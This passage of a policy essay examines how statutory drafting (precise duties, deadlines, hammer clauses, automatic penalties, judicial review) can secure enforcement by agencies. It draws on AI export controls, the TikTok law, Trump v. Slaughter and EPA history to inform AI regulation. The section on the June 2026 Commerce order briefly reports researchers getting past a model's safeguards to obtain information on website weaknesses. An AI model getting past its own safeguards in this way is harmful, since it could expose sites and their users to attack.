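The agency's own duties can also be rules or standards, and the difference is sharper for an agency than for a company. The Secretary of Commerce could do nothing for years under a duty to "ensure that developers manage catastrophic risk" and probably never lose a case. But a court could enforce a seemingly trivial duty to publish, by 1 March each year, the name of every developer that failed to file a report.

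A drafter could add something like this to the invented Act:

> Within 60 days of receiving a complaint that a company released a covered model without the required report, the Secretary shall decide whether the company did so and publish the decision with reasons. If the company did so, the Secretary shall, within another 30 days, assess a penalty of $1 million for each day the report is late. A court may review the decision or a failure to decide.

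The clause follows *Dunlop* in starting with a complaint and *Norton* in requiring a discrete act by a date. It works only because the company's own duty is precise, so anyone can check whether a report exists. If the question were whether the company took reasonable care, an unwilling Secretary could always find that it had and give a few pages of plausible reasons, and judges would be reluctant to disagree. Precision in the duty and the proof therefore removes the judgement that an unwilling official could use to avoid enforcement, a benefit that the cost comparisons leave out.

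### Policies of general nonenforcement

A person who sues to compel enforcement also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In 2021 the Biden administration told immigration officers to prioritize suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and recent arrivals. Texas and Louisiana sued, citing statutes under which the government "shall" arrest certain other noncitizens. A trial judge found that the policy cost the states money and struck it down. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), eight Supreme Court justices rejected the suit. Five of them, led by Justice Kavanaugh, relied on a 1973 principle that nobody has standing to contest a prosecutor's policies unless they face prosecution themselves. The other three thought that the states were injured but that the lower courts had no power to order an effective remedy.

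The Supreme Court stressed that its decision was narrow. It said the result might differ if Congress authorised a defined group of injured people to sue over weak enforcement and allowed judges to order more of it. The justices did not say that such a law would be valid, and they noted the government's view that it could intrude on the President's constitutional powers. The result might also differ if the executive abandoned the statute entirely, as the Court had suggested in *Heckler*. Justice Gorsuch found these limits puzzling because, if the President's discretion comes from the Constitution, it ought to cover all federal laws, including those that have nothing to do with arrests. The Congressional Research Service (2023) expected the decision to make it harder for states to challenge federal enforcement policies outside immigration too.

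Courts have occasionally struck down a blanket policy of non-enforcement. In 2017 the FDA postponed, by about four years, the date by which makers of e-cigarettes already on the market had to apply for its approval. Doctors' groups sued, and in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. FDA* (2019) a federal judge in Maryland held that the agency had exceeded its discretion and in effect rewritten the statute. He then gave manufacturers ten months to apply. An AI statute that required approval before release would be open to the same kind of delay, so the ruling is encouraging. But a similar group would now have a harder time getting into court, because the Supreme Court held in 2024, in a case about an abortion drug, that medical associations could not get standing by spending money to oppose the FDA's decisions.

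### Why chip laws start from a weaker position

These openings are of little use for chip controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department controls exports, exempts the functions carried out under it from the APA's chapters on rulemaking and judicial review. A company that Commerce wants to fine still gets a hearing. But a person who thinks Commerce has abandoned a control can't sue under the APA, so a court won't reach the question of whether the refusal to enforce was an abdication.

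Constitutional claims survive the exemption, as does a narrow claim that an official acted with no legal authority. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese yarn maker sued after Commerce put it on a list of restricted buyers over alleged forced labour. The appeals court in Washington held that the exemption ruled out an APA claim. To win on the narrow claim, the company had to show a plain violation of an unambiguous, mandatory provision, and it failed to do so.

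There are reasons for the exemption, since export controls involve secret intelligence and diplomacy, and smugglers could act before a court rules. But if a bill adds limits on chip sales to the 2018 Act without providing for judicial review, those limits inherit the exemption, and courts can't make the executive apply them, however exact they are. Congress could avoid this by adding a sentence that provides for review of specified duties, such as a duty to deny a licence for chips above a stated performance, or by putting the limits in a separate law.

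The exemption also lets Commerce change its regulations quickly, without first publishing a proposal and waiting for comments, which makes its handling of the AI Diffusion Rule rather odd.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published a regulation that sorted countries into three tiers to determine who could buy advanced AI chips. It also required licences to export the weights (learned parameters) of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies were due to start complying with most of the regulation on 15 May. On 13 May, Commerce issued a press release that called the policy ill-conceived and said the department had told its enforcement staff to ignore the regulation.

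Commerce did not repeal the regulation. One version of its press release "announced" a rescission, another "initiated" one, and Commerce later said it had only begun the process. A final rule rescinding parts of the regulation went to the White House for review in February 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the White House announced in March that Commerce had withdrawn the rescission.

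In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. If so, Commerce should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), dated 12 May, that the nonenforcement policy was a rule because it applied to every exporter, had future effect and changed official policy. The promised rescission was not a rule, because Commerce had not taken the steps to carry it out.

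Commerce had two main defences. It argued that the announcement was not final because the rulemaking was still to come. GAO replied that the instruction to staff was complete in itself, with no draft or comment period. Commerce also argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion, which would put the announcement under an exception for internal procedures. But it had weakened this argument by telling GAO that nonenforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

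GAO's earlier decisions suggest that an agency may decide whom to pursue first and when, but that it in substance makes new law if it suspends an obligation for everybody. When the Education Department spared student borrowers penalties for missed payments for a year, payments remained due and interest kept growing, so the borrowers' obligations had not changed. When the Justice Department adopted a "zero-tolerance" policy on illegal entry, it only reassigned prosecutors within existing law. But when the credit union regulator dropped a requirement to report certain fee income, GAO treated that as a rule, and it found the chip announcement similar.

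The decision had little effect. Warren had it printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May, which the Senate treats as starting the clock for a fast-track resolution to cancel a rule. The law firm Pillsbury noted that Commerce had not submitted the press release to Congress or indicated whether it would. In mid-2026 the regulation was still on the books and still unenforced, and Commerce planned to rescind it formally by the end of September, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). GAO cannot order an agency to act. President Trump was also unlikely to sign a resolution against his own administration's policy, and even if one passed, Commerce could still decline to enforce the regulation case by case.

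Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. It could still penalise a June 2025 sale in the first half of 2030, more than a year after the next presidential term begins. So an unenforced rule may still deter a cautious company if the penalty is large and a later administration might enforce it.

The announcement also caused confusion about what remained in force. The abandoned rule had required a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China, and on 31 May 2026 Commerce issued guidance confirming that such sales need one. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank that favours strict controls, inferred in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that American firms had probably been making these sales for a year through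 a loophole. The title goes too far, since Commerce's position, as Miller & Chevalier describe it, was that older regulations had required these licences all along. But FDD has a point about clarity, because a formal repeal would have had to specify which requirements survived.

### TikTok

If Congress wrote such controls into a statute, an agency couldn't disown them by press release. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of April 2024 is about as good a test as any law could be of whether a statute secures enforcement. It named TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, and made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute the app in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The penalty was $5,000 for each user who gained access as a result, or up to $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users. The President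 could grant one extension of up to 90 days, but only after certifying to Congress that a sale was well under way. Under the Act, the Attorney General "shall" investigate potential violations and, on finding one, "shall pursue enforcement". The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the TikTok ban for 75 days. He did not certify a sale or use the extension the Act allowed. Further orders extended the pause to a year. In January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal that put the American business in a joint venture and left ByteDance with 19.9 per cent, just below the 20 per cent stake that the Act counts as foreign control.

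The sanction still had some effect. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores in January and did not restore it until 13 February, more than three weeks after the President's order. They did so after the Justice Department assured them in writing that they would face no penalties. In later letters, which became public in July 2025, the Attorney General stated that the companies had broken no law, gave up any claims against them, and reasoned that the Act could not interfere with the President's national security and foreign affairs duties. This is a much broader justification than a shortage of resources. In *United States v. Texas*, the Supreme Court had expressly said it was not recognising any general presidential power to disregard statutes.

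Three of the statute's four parts were about as precise as drafting can make them. The fourth, the sanction, set an exact amount but depended on the Attorney General to enforce it, and the Act gave nobody an express right to make him act. Congress might have done better to bar the Justice Department from waiving claims under the Act, or to let somebody else collect the penalty. The companies followed the law during those three weeks, when a later administration could still have sued them, which suggests that the waiver mattered.

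### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Thirteen months after abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, Commerce used the same export powers to impose new restrictions. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that two of its models, Mythos and Fable 5, were now under export restrictions. Anthropic could no longer give any foreign national access, which in theory included its own foreign employees. It shut the models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

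According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the order followed evidence that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information about weaknesses in websites. One security executive thought this information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. The public learned of the order from Anthropic, not the government. The commentary also questions whether export law, designed for transfers of fixed information between known parties, covers models that answer questions for the public. It adds that other companies sold models with similar abilities but apparently received no such letter. Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

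Cato's commentary is an opinion piece, and the government may have had better reasons than it made public. Still, Commerce had refused the previous year to apply a published regulation on the weights of advanced models, which set a threshold that every developer could check in advance. It then restricted one developer's models by letter, under criteria that nobody outside the government could read.

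Anthropic would have had trouble challenging the letter in court, because the exemption that shields Commerce's inaction also covers its actions. A company can still argue that the government singled it out unconstitutionally, but judges expect proof that officials left similar companies alone and acted for a forbidden reason, such as punishing speech. A company seldom has that proof in the first week.

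Congress's fears of inaction and overreach therefore call for different drafting in the same statute. To prevent inaction, Congress should specify what the agency must do. To limit overreach, it should state what the agency may do, on what findings and for how long, and make this the only route. If Congress writes a good emergency power but leaves the older, vaguer one in place, officials will use whichever has fewer conditions.

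### The case for discretion

Agencies need some discretion, even though these examples can make it look like a licence to ignore Congress. No agency can pursue every violation, and few people would want one to. The Supreme Court observed in the Texas case that the immigration statutes had been in their current form for 27 years, and that all five administrations in that time had lacked the resources to arrest everyone covered. If Congress requires complete enforcement but funds only a tenth of it, officials still have to choose which violations to pursue, and they will do so less openly.

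Discretion also lets an agency compensate for badly drawn rules. Kumar and Manning forecast that most models above a fixed compute threshold will soon be well behind the leaders. A sensible agency would concentrate on the few at the frontier and send the developers of the others only a letter. If it had to act on every complaint, rivals and activists would choose its cases. Suppose an agency can finish 24 investigations a year and receives 120 complaints, mostly about late paperwork for obsolete models. If it cannot set priorities, it has a five-year backlog, and the one serious complaint could wait years.

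A single agency can also enforce some rules vigorously while neglecting others. In February 2026, while leaving the AI Diffusion Rule unenforced, Commerce made the chip equipment maker Applied Materials pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments. It was the second-largest penalty in the export bureau's history and the maximum the law allowed. In July 2025, the chip design company Cadence had faced $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures. Miller & Chevalier report that the bureau's enforcement budget rose by $44 million for 2026. Commerce's leaders evidently disliked the Diffusion Rule but were willing to enforce other policies.

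They also had a lawful way to drop a policy they disliked. During trade talks with China, Commerce wanted to suspend another new control, which covered companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms. It formally moved the control's effective date to November 2026, so exporters knew what the law was and how long the pause would last.

A statute can let an agency set enforcement priorities in good faith. Congress might require a decision on every complaint about a missing safety report, since those can be decided quickly, and let the agency choose which complaints about inadequate safeguards to pursue. It might also let the agency close minor cases with a warning, as long as it publishes a count of them. These distinctions take some effort to draft, but they give defenders of discretion most of what they reasonably want.

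### What an independent agency would add

Congress used to have another way to protect enforcement from presidential interference: it could assign enforcement to a commission whose members the President could fire only for cause. In March 2025, President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any misconduct. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the protection from dismissal was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it.

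The reasoning would cover nearly any AI regulator with enough power to be effective. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power because it issues binding regulations, decides cases in-house and sues on behalf of the United States. On the same day, the Court upheld similar protection from removal for the governors of the Federal Reserve, relying on the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI commission would lack. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that some of the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and noted that the majority made no exception for civil service protections. A career enforcement director might therefore be no more protected than a commissioner, although other precedents still protect many federal workers.

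The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists what Congress can still do. It can require a quorum, so that a commission cannot act with too few members, or require more than a bare majority, which would give the minority party's members a say. The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees. All of these make it harder for a commission to act, which would help restrain a regulator that wanted to invent new powers over chatbots but would also help a President who wants no enforcement. That President could leave seats empty until the commission lost its quorum, without announcing a policy.

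Agency independence never fully prevented nonenforcement. The presumption in *Heckler* covers agencies generally, so a commission whose members had secure tenure could also decline a case without justifying the decision in court. Secure tenure protected commissioners whom the industry had won over as much as those who wanted to enforce the law.

A body outside the executive branch can at least monitor enforcement. GAO belongs to Congress, and the President cannot dismiss its head. The Constitution bars GAO from enforcing the law against companies, but a statute could require it to report every year how many missing safety reports the regulator knew about and what the regulator did in each case. A standing duty to report might avoid delays like the one after Commerce's press release, when GAO's decision came a year later and only because a senator asked.

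## Deadlines, lists and automatic penalties in environmental statutes

Congress has set statutory deadlines for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since President Nixon created it in 1970. Many members expected polluting industries to win the new agency over, and they drafted its statutes to guard against this. By 1989 Congress and the courts had set EPA about 800 deadlines (Lazarus 1991, *The Tragedy of Distrust in the Implementation of Federal Environmental Law*). Congress also tried lists of pollutants, numerical limits, bans that took effect if EPA was late, and penalties that companies owed without anyone suing them. Some worked far better than others.

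### Air toxics before and after 1990

The 1970 Clean Air Act required EPA to identify "hazardous" air pollutants, such as those that cause cancer, and to limit each one to a level that left "an ample margin of safety to protect public health". The tests for listing a pollutant and for setting its limit were both standards, but the deadlines were strict. EPA had 90 days to publish its first list. After listing a pollutant, it had 180 days to propose a limit and another 180 to make the limit final.

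By 1990 EPA had listed eight pollutants and set limits for seven of them, including asbestos, benzene and mercury. A House committee counted about 275 toxic pollutants in all.

The requirement of an "ample margin of safety" was strict as well as vague. Many carcinogens have no known safe dose, so a literal reading meant zero emissions and closed factories, and the Act left little room to consider cost. But the deadlines for setting a limit began only when EPA chose to list a pollutant. As Lazarus explains, EPA kept pollutants off the list to avoid triggering requirements that it considered unworkable. In 1977 Congress ordered EPA to deal quickly with four specific pollutants, but this did little to speed up the rest.

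In 1990 Congress wrote a list of 189 pollutants into the Clean Air Act. EPA had to identify the industries that emitted them, set limits for 40 categories of plant within two years, and cover the rest in stages within ten. For large plants, each limit now had to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the cleanest 12 per cent of plants in the same industry, or by the cleanest five in a small industry. EPA therefore no longer had to decide how much cancer was acceptable before it could act, but it was to review the remaining health risk eight years later.

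Congress also added a hammer clause, a consequence that takes effect automatically if the agency misses a deadline. If EPA was more than 18 months late in setting limits for an industry, every large plant in that industry had to apply for a permit, and the permit writer, usually a state official, had to set an equivalent limit for that plant alone.

| | 1970 to 1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the pollutants | EPA | Congress, which listed 189 |
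| Required level | Safe, with an ample margin | At least as clean as the best plants |
| If EPA did nothing | No limit | Permits written plant by plant |
| Limits issued | For 7 pollutants in 20 years | 96 rules for 158 categories of plant by 2004 |

The figures in the last column come from GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2006), which also found that EPA had met only four of the 158 deadlines. It was up to a year late on 23, one to two years late on 68, and more than two years late on 63. But a senior EPA official told the auditors that the agency had never issued so many standards for one programme so quickly.

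The comparison overstates what precision achieved by itself. The 1990 duty was also easier to carry out, and President George H.W. Bush had proposed the overhaul, so EPA was not working against the White House. The hammer clause was also weaker than it looked. In April 2002, a month before the last group of permit applications was due, EPA amended its regulations to split each application in two and gave companies two more years to submit the substantive part. An environmental group sued and won earlier dates in a settlement, and EPA issued its last rules before many states had to write permits. A drafter who wants an automatic consequence should put its working details in the statute, where an agency that misses its deadline can't rewrite them.

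Evidence about air quality is weaker than evidence about rules. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* says that the earlier programme had not substantially reduced toxic emissions. Industry reports put the 1987 total at 2.7 billion pounds, or 1.35 million tons, and EPA's estimates of the resulting cancer deaths ranged from 300 to 3,000 a year. In 2002 large plants emitted about 0.9 million tons, 20 per cent of the 4.6 million tons from all sources. The apparent fall of a third in industrial emissions may not be real, because the 1987 figure comes from companies' own reports under a different law, with a different list of chemicals. EPA has since estimated that its rules removed about 1.5 million tons a year from industrial sources. But GAO found in 2006 that the agency had no reliable data on how far its rules had reduced the risk to health.

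The schedule also influenced EPA's priorities. Small sources such as dry cleaners emitted more in total than large plants, but by 2006 EPA had covered only 16 of the 70 small-source categories it had to regulate. The air toxics programme's share of EPA's clean air funding was at least 18 per cent from 2000 to 2003, but was 12 per cent in 2005.

Congress's list has changed little in 36 years. EPA has removed four substances and added one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). The limits have been easier to undo, because EPA writes them by regulation. In 2026 it repealed a 2024 rule that had tightened the limits on coal-fired power plants, and the Senate voted not to take up a resolution against the repeal. Although the 1990 text restricts EPA's discretion, it lets the President exempt a plant for two years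 at a time if the necessary technology is unavailable and national security requires the exemption. President Trump used that power in 2025 to exempt dozens of coal plants from the 2024 rule.

### The 1970 car standards

Even in 1970, Congress set the emissions level for cars itself rather than leaving it to EPA. It required a 90 per cent cut in three pollutants by set dates. The industry didn't yet have the technology to comply, and the Act allowed EPA to extend the deadlines by only one year.

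| Pollutant | Final limit (grams per mile) | Model year in the 1970 Act | Model year when the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, in stages |

EPA's first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused the carmakers an extension in 1972. A federal appeals court sent the decision back, and in 1973 he gave them the extra year but set interim limits strict enough to put catalytic converters on most 1975 models. Congress postponed the final limits in 1974 and again in 1977, when it also relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides to 1.0 gram per mile. It did not restore the original figure until the 1990 amendments.

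Lazarus (1991) counts the car standards among EPA's missed goals, and the original deadlines were missed. But by 1981 the limits in force required new cars to emit about 90 per cent less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than 1970 models, and about 75 per cent less nitrogen oxide. Putting the numbers in the statute also made delay conspicuous. Once EPA had used up its limited power to extend the deadlines, carmakers had to persuade both chambers of Congress and the President to change the law, and the argument was still about a specific figure. If the statute had only required emissions cuts "as far as practicable", the agency could have agreed to much smaller cuts in a meeting.

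The sanction was less well designed. A manufacturer that sold cars without certification faced a penalty of up to $10,000 per car, in an industry that sold around ten million cars a year. Nobody expected the government to shut down General Motors, so the companies could treat the deadline as the start of a negotiation. The TikTok law's theoretical $850 billion penalty had the same weakness, since a company gains some power over the government when enforcing a penalty against it would badly harm the country.

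### Hammer clauses in the hazardous waste law

Congress passed its first hazardous waste law in 1976 and gave EPA 18 months to write the main regulations. EPA met none of the deadlines. Anne Gorsuch later became President Reagan's first EPA administrator, and in her first year the agency sent 84 per cent fewer cases to the Justice Department for enforcement. EPA also lifted a ban on putting liquid chemicals in hazardous waste landfills, but restored it three weeks later after a public outcry. Gorsuch resigned in 1983 during a dispute with Congress over enforcement files.

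The following year Congress passed amendments that set more than sixty new deadlines by Lazarus's count, though a court quoted by Mastrodimos (2023) found "at least forty-four". Some deadlines had hammer provisions, which would take effect automatically if the agency missed the deadline. *Congress in 1984* (Conner, 1984) attributed the strict hammer provision to a "profound distrust" of Reagan's environmental officials.

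The main hammer would ban land disposal of each type of hazardous waste on a set date unless EPA had by then written a treatment standard for it, which would let companies bury the waste after treating it. The date for solvents and dioxins was November 1986. EPA had to divide the rest of its list into thirds, with dates in August 1988, June 1989 and May 1990.

Missing the dates for the first two thirds triggered a "soft" hammer, under which companies could go on using landfills that met certain construction requirements if they certified that no practical treatment was available. In May 1990 a "hard" hammer would bar companies from putting any listed waste that still lacked a standard in the ground.

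EPA issued the rule on solvents and dioxins on time. It left many wastes in the first two of the three scheduled groups without standards and let the soft hammer apply to them. By the hard deadline in May 1990 it had set standards for all the remaining wastes, including those it had skipped, although it gave some industries up to two more years because there were too few treatment plants. The same amendments required EPA to revise its requirements for ordinary municipal landfills by March 1988 but attached no hammer to that deadline. EPA issued the revision in October 1991.

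This is about the best evidence that an automatic consequence changes what an agency does. EPA was more punctual when the consequences of being late were more severe, even though the agency, the statute and the general subject were the same. Some of the difference may arise because Congress probably attached hammers to the dates it cared about most, which EPA would have put first anyway.

The hammer worked by making regulated companies want the regulation. Companies usually gain from an agency's delay and lobby for it. But under the hammer, a chemical company could not legally dispose of its waste if EPA delayed, so it wanted EPA to finish and had good reason to complain to the White House if it didn't.

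Congress used the same method on the companies themselves. Owners of landfills and similar sites operating on temporary permission had to certify by 8 November 1985 that they monitored groundwater and could pay for accidents. Sites without a certificate lost their permission that day, without EPA having to bring a case. Most sites could not certify and had to stop taking waste. EPA still had to find and sue any owner who carried on.

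Haste weakened some of EPA's rules. When industry challenged the rule on solvents and dioxins, the federal appeals court in Washington sent it back because EPA had not adequately explained its choice of treatment standards. In another hazardous waste case, the court rejected EPA's listing of six materials and acknowledged that an earlier court order might have rushed the agency into compiling a thin record. A hammer provision can force an agency to issue a rule but can't ensure that the rule is good. The 1984 amendments partly addressed this by requiring treatment that "substantially" reduced a waste's toxicity or its tendency to spread, so an unwilling EPA could not have escaped the ban by issuing an empty regulation, because a court could have struck it down.

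### Acid rain

The 1990 amendments that rewrote the air toxics programme also dealt with sulphur dioxide, which comes mainly from coal-fired power plants and causes acid rain. Congress set a cap that would eventually limit power plants to 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what they had emitted in 1980. The limits first applied to 110 large plants in 1995 and were extended to most of the others in 2000.

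Each plant received allowances for one ton apiece. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later years. Instruments in the chimneys measured the gas continuously, and companies sent EPA the hourly readings every quarter. At the end of the year EPA compared each plant's tons with its allowances. A company that was short owed $2,000 for every excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and the money was due "without demand". It also had to make up the excess from the next year's allowances.

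Suppose a plant held 10,000 allowances and emitted 10,300 tons. Its owner would owe 300 × $2,000 = $600,000 and have 300 fewer allowances the next year. Allowances mostly sold for less than $200 in the 1990s. At $150 each, the owner could have avoided the penalty by buying 300 more for $45,000.

Every plant complied in each of the first five years, and in later years excess emissions were usually a tiny fraction of 1 per cent of the total. The plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell from about 15.7 million tons in 1990 to 8.9 million in 2007, below the final cap three years early. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, because cheaper rail transport had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming competitive in the Midwest. That may explain why complying was so cheap, but not why so few plants broke the rules.

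The trigger, duty, proof and sanction were all rules, so none of them depended on an official's judgment. A hostile administrator could presumably have refused to collect a penalty, but the company would still have owed it, and any newspaper could have calculated the amount from the published readings. The sanction was also credible because it would hurt one company while having only a trivial effect on the national electricity supply.

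EPA was late here too. GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2005) counted 26 dated requirements in the acid rain part of the 1990 amendments, of which EPA met eight on time. When it was late, it was late by 15 months on average, compared with 25 months for air toxics. GAO points out that the acid rain programme covered a specified number of plants in a single industry, while the air toxics programme covered 174 categories of source across many industries. (GAO's 2006 count of 158 leaves out the smaller sources.)

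### How often agencies meet deadlines

A 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that only about 14 per cent of the deadlines in environmental statutes had been met. EPA was responsible for 86 per cent of the deadlines, and states and companies for the rest. By then EPA had met none of the dates for achieving the country's air and water quality goals. A third of the deadlines allowed six months or less, which is a bad sign for the 180-day deadlines in AI bills.

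Twenty years later GAO looked at 338 dated requirements in three parts of the 1990 amendments:

| Outcome by April 2005 | Requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met on time | 37 | 11% |
| Met late | 256 | 76% |
| Not met | 45 | 13% |

The 87 per cent that EPA eventually met matters more than the 11 per cent to a legislature that fears an agency will do nothing. GAO concluded that the deadlines had played an important part because they gave EPA a structure for a very large amount of work. But late rules mean years of extra pollution. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, reviewed more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines and found that EPA had missed 84 per cent of them, by an average of 4.3 years.

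These figures don't measure the effect of deadlines, because they don't show how long the agency would have taken without one. Congress may also set deadlines mostly for difficult tasks. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) compared federal rulemakings with and without deadlines. Those with deadlines moved modestly faster, but agencies were more likely to skip the usual round of public comment. Legislators who want both speed and public scrutiny may therefore have to require the comment period explicitly.

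The R Street Institute's *Study: Agencies miss rulemaking deadlines half the time* estimates that federal agencies met fewer than half of their statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014 but nearly 80 per cent of court-ordered ones (nearly 90 per cent for EPA). A statutory deadline is therefore much more effective if somebody can sue to enforce it, as citizens can under most environmental statutes.

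A drawback of relying on lawsuits is that whoever sues first chooses which overdue duty to enforce. In 2006 senior EPA officials told GAO that outside groups largely set the air toxics programme's agenda by suing over missed deadlines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadline Citizen Suits* argues that Congress meant deadlines and citizen suits to prevent capture by industry, but set so many dates that other interest groups captured the agency instead. Still, these groups can demand only what Congress has already ordered, so they have less power than an industry that can persuade an agency to ignore the statute.

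Setting too many deadlines also gives an agency back the discretion that deadlines take away. In December 1985 EPA's administrator, Lee Thomas, complained of "deadline gridlock", meaning more deadlines than the agency could possibly meet. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported that Thomas did not say which ones EPA would miss. EPA's leaders could choose which ones to neglect, as the nursing-home inspectors could with their thousand requirements.

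### Lazarus and the cycle of distrust

Lazarus thinks deadlines and detailed statutory instructions helped cause the failures that Congress blamed on EPA. In his account, Congress demands something impossible by an early date. The agency misses it, environmental groups sue, and several committees hold hearings to condemn the delay. Congress then passes a stricter statute with more dates and less discretion, which the agency also fails to carry out. Each failure seems to justify Congress's distrust of the agency. Ruckelshaus, who ran EPA twice, described the same spiral.

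Money is central to the argument because the committees that wrote the statutes did not control the budget. Between fiscal years 1981 and 1984, EPA's operating budget fell by 22 per cent while its duties grew. A former official calculated that the water programme had lost 43 per cent of its purchasing power since 1981, while the number of pollutants it had to regulate rose from five to several hundred. Jamie Whitten, the congressman whose subcommittee first controlled EPA's budget, remarked that a legislator might write a law three times as strong as he wanted in the hope of getting it fully carried out. Whitten also openly used the budget to hold back environmental laws.

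EPA could get into as much trouble by obeying the statute as by violating it. The 1970 Clean Air Act required states to meet air quality goals by measures that could include "transportation controls". Courts would not let EPA postpone these controls, so it began to require plans that would have restricted driving and parking. State and local officials were furious, and Congress used a spending bill to stop EPA from enforcing much of what the Act had called for.

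Lazarus lists further harms. Opponents challenged more than 80 per cent of EPA's major regulations in court, so its lawyers gained influence at the expense of its scientists. Officials turned to informal guidance, which attracted less scrutiny. Skilled staff left, and the agency spent its remaining time on whatever angered its overseers. By the late 1980s EPA's own analysts thought it was putting too much effort into abandoned waste sites and too little into toxic air pollution. Lazarus considers the loss of innovation the worst result. Suspicious committees caused it by blocking approaches such as market incentives that gave the agency more flexibility.

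Lazarus makes several of the replies himself in the article. He accepts that impossible deadlines signaled to the public that pollution was urgent, gave environmental groups an advantage in argument over richer opponents, and helped EPA resist White House pressure. He also accepts that close oversight exposed real neglect and corruption, and that detailed statutes made Congress take responsibility for hard choices it had earlier left to the agency.

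The distrust was partly justified. Lazarus attributes Gorsuch's time at EPA to conflict between the branches and to a public that wanted clean air without the costs. That may be right, but a legislator who saw enforcement referrals fall by 84 per cent in a year would have been foolish to respond by granting broad discretion. Congress was also not responsible for every failure. Tatel (2019), a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, admires much of what agencies do but writes that he has "too often" seen them read their statutes carelessly under presidents of both parties.

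The results are a stronger reply. Between 1970 and 2004, total US emissions of six major air pollutants fell by 54 per cent while the economy, population and traffic all grew. Lazarus acknowledged significant improvements in his own time, but he wrote before the results of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments were known. Congress still distrusted EPA when it passed them, and it included hundreds of duties with deadlines. EPA missed most of the deadlines but issued the 96 air toxics rules, and the acid rain programme beat its target.

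Lazarus's evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than his title suggests. Mandates that nobody could carry out, or that Congress would not fund, led to failure and then more distrust, but precise mandates that were achievable did not. The air toxics programme of 1970 counts against the usual reading of his argument, because its central requirement was a broad standard and it produced the worst paralysis. It stalled because the standard was absolute. EPA could either interpret it in ways that closed factories or avoid applying it, and it mostly avoided applying it.

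### Conditions that AI shares, and some it doesn't

The acid rain programme depended on an instrument that could measure how many tons of sulphur dioxide a chimney emitted. Congress's list of 189 toxic pollutants was less useful where measurement was poor. GAO's 1991 report *Air Pollution* warned that EPA planned to use generic measurement methods for as many as 144 of them, which could make permits difficult to enforce in court.

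No instrument measures how much a model adds to the risk of a disaster. Training compute is more like the amount of coal a power plant burns than the sulphur it emits. Two plants that burn the same amount of coal can emit very different amounts of sulphur, depending on the coal and the filters, and a regulator who could measure only the coal could not reward the cleaner plant. An automatic penalty for each training operation above a limit would be easy to write, but it would punish developers for scale whether or not they had made their models safe.

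A pollutant's health effects also don't change over time. Benzene caused cancer in 1990 and still does, so Congress could write a list of pollutants into the statute and leave it for decades. A statutory list of dangerous AI capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, might last fairly well because the harms themselves are old, but a list of the tests that detect those capabilities would become outdated much faster.

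The 1990 method of setting limits looks better suited to fast change because it bases them on what the best plants achieve instead of a fixed number. A legislature could likewise require every AI developer to match the security practices of the leading few. In a small industry, though, the Clean Air Act uses the average of the best five plants. If there are only about five frontier developers, the "best five" is the whole industry, and companies that all neglected the same risk would all be close to compliance. GAO had a similar concern in 1991 about categories of plant so narrow that the resulting limits would only confirm existing practice. The method also assumes that someone can rank the performers, which again requires measurement.

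AI regulation also has the advantage of small numbers. A regulator would have only a handful of developers to watch, far fewer than the estimated 84,000 large sources of toxic air pollution that EPA faced, and Congress could afford to fund the work properly. Whether developers can comply depends on the duty. Any of them can publish a report by a fixed date, but they have no proven way to guarantee that a model will never assist in an attack. Power plants in 1990, by contrast, could already buy filters or cleaner coal.

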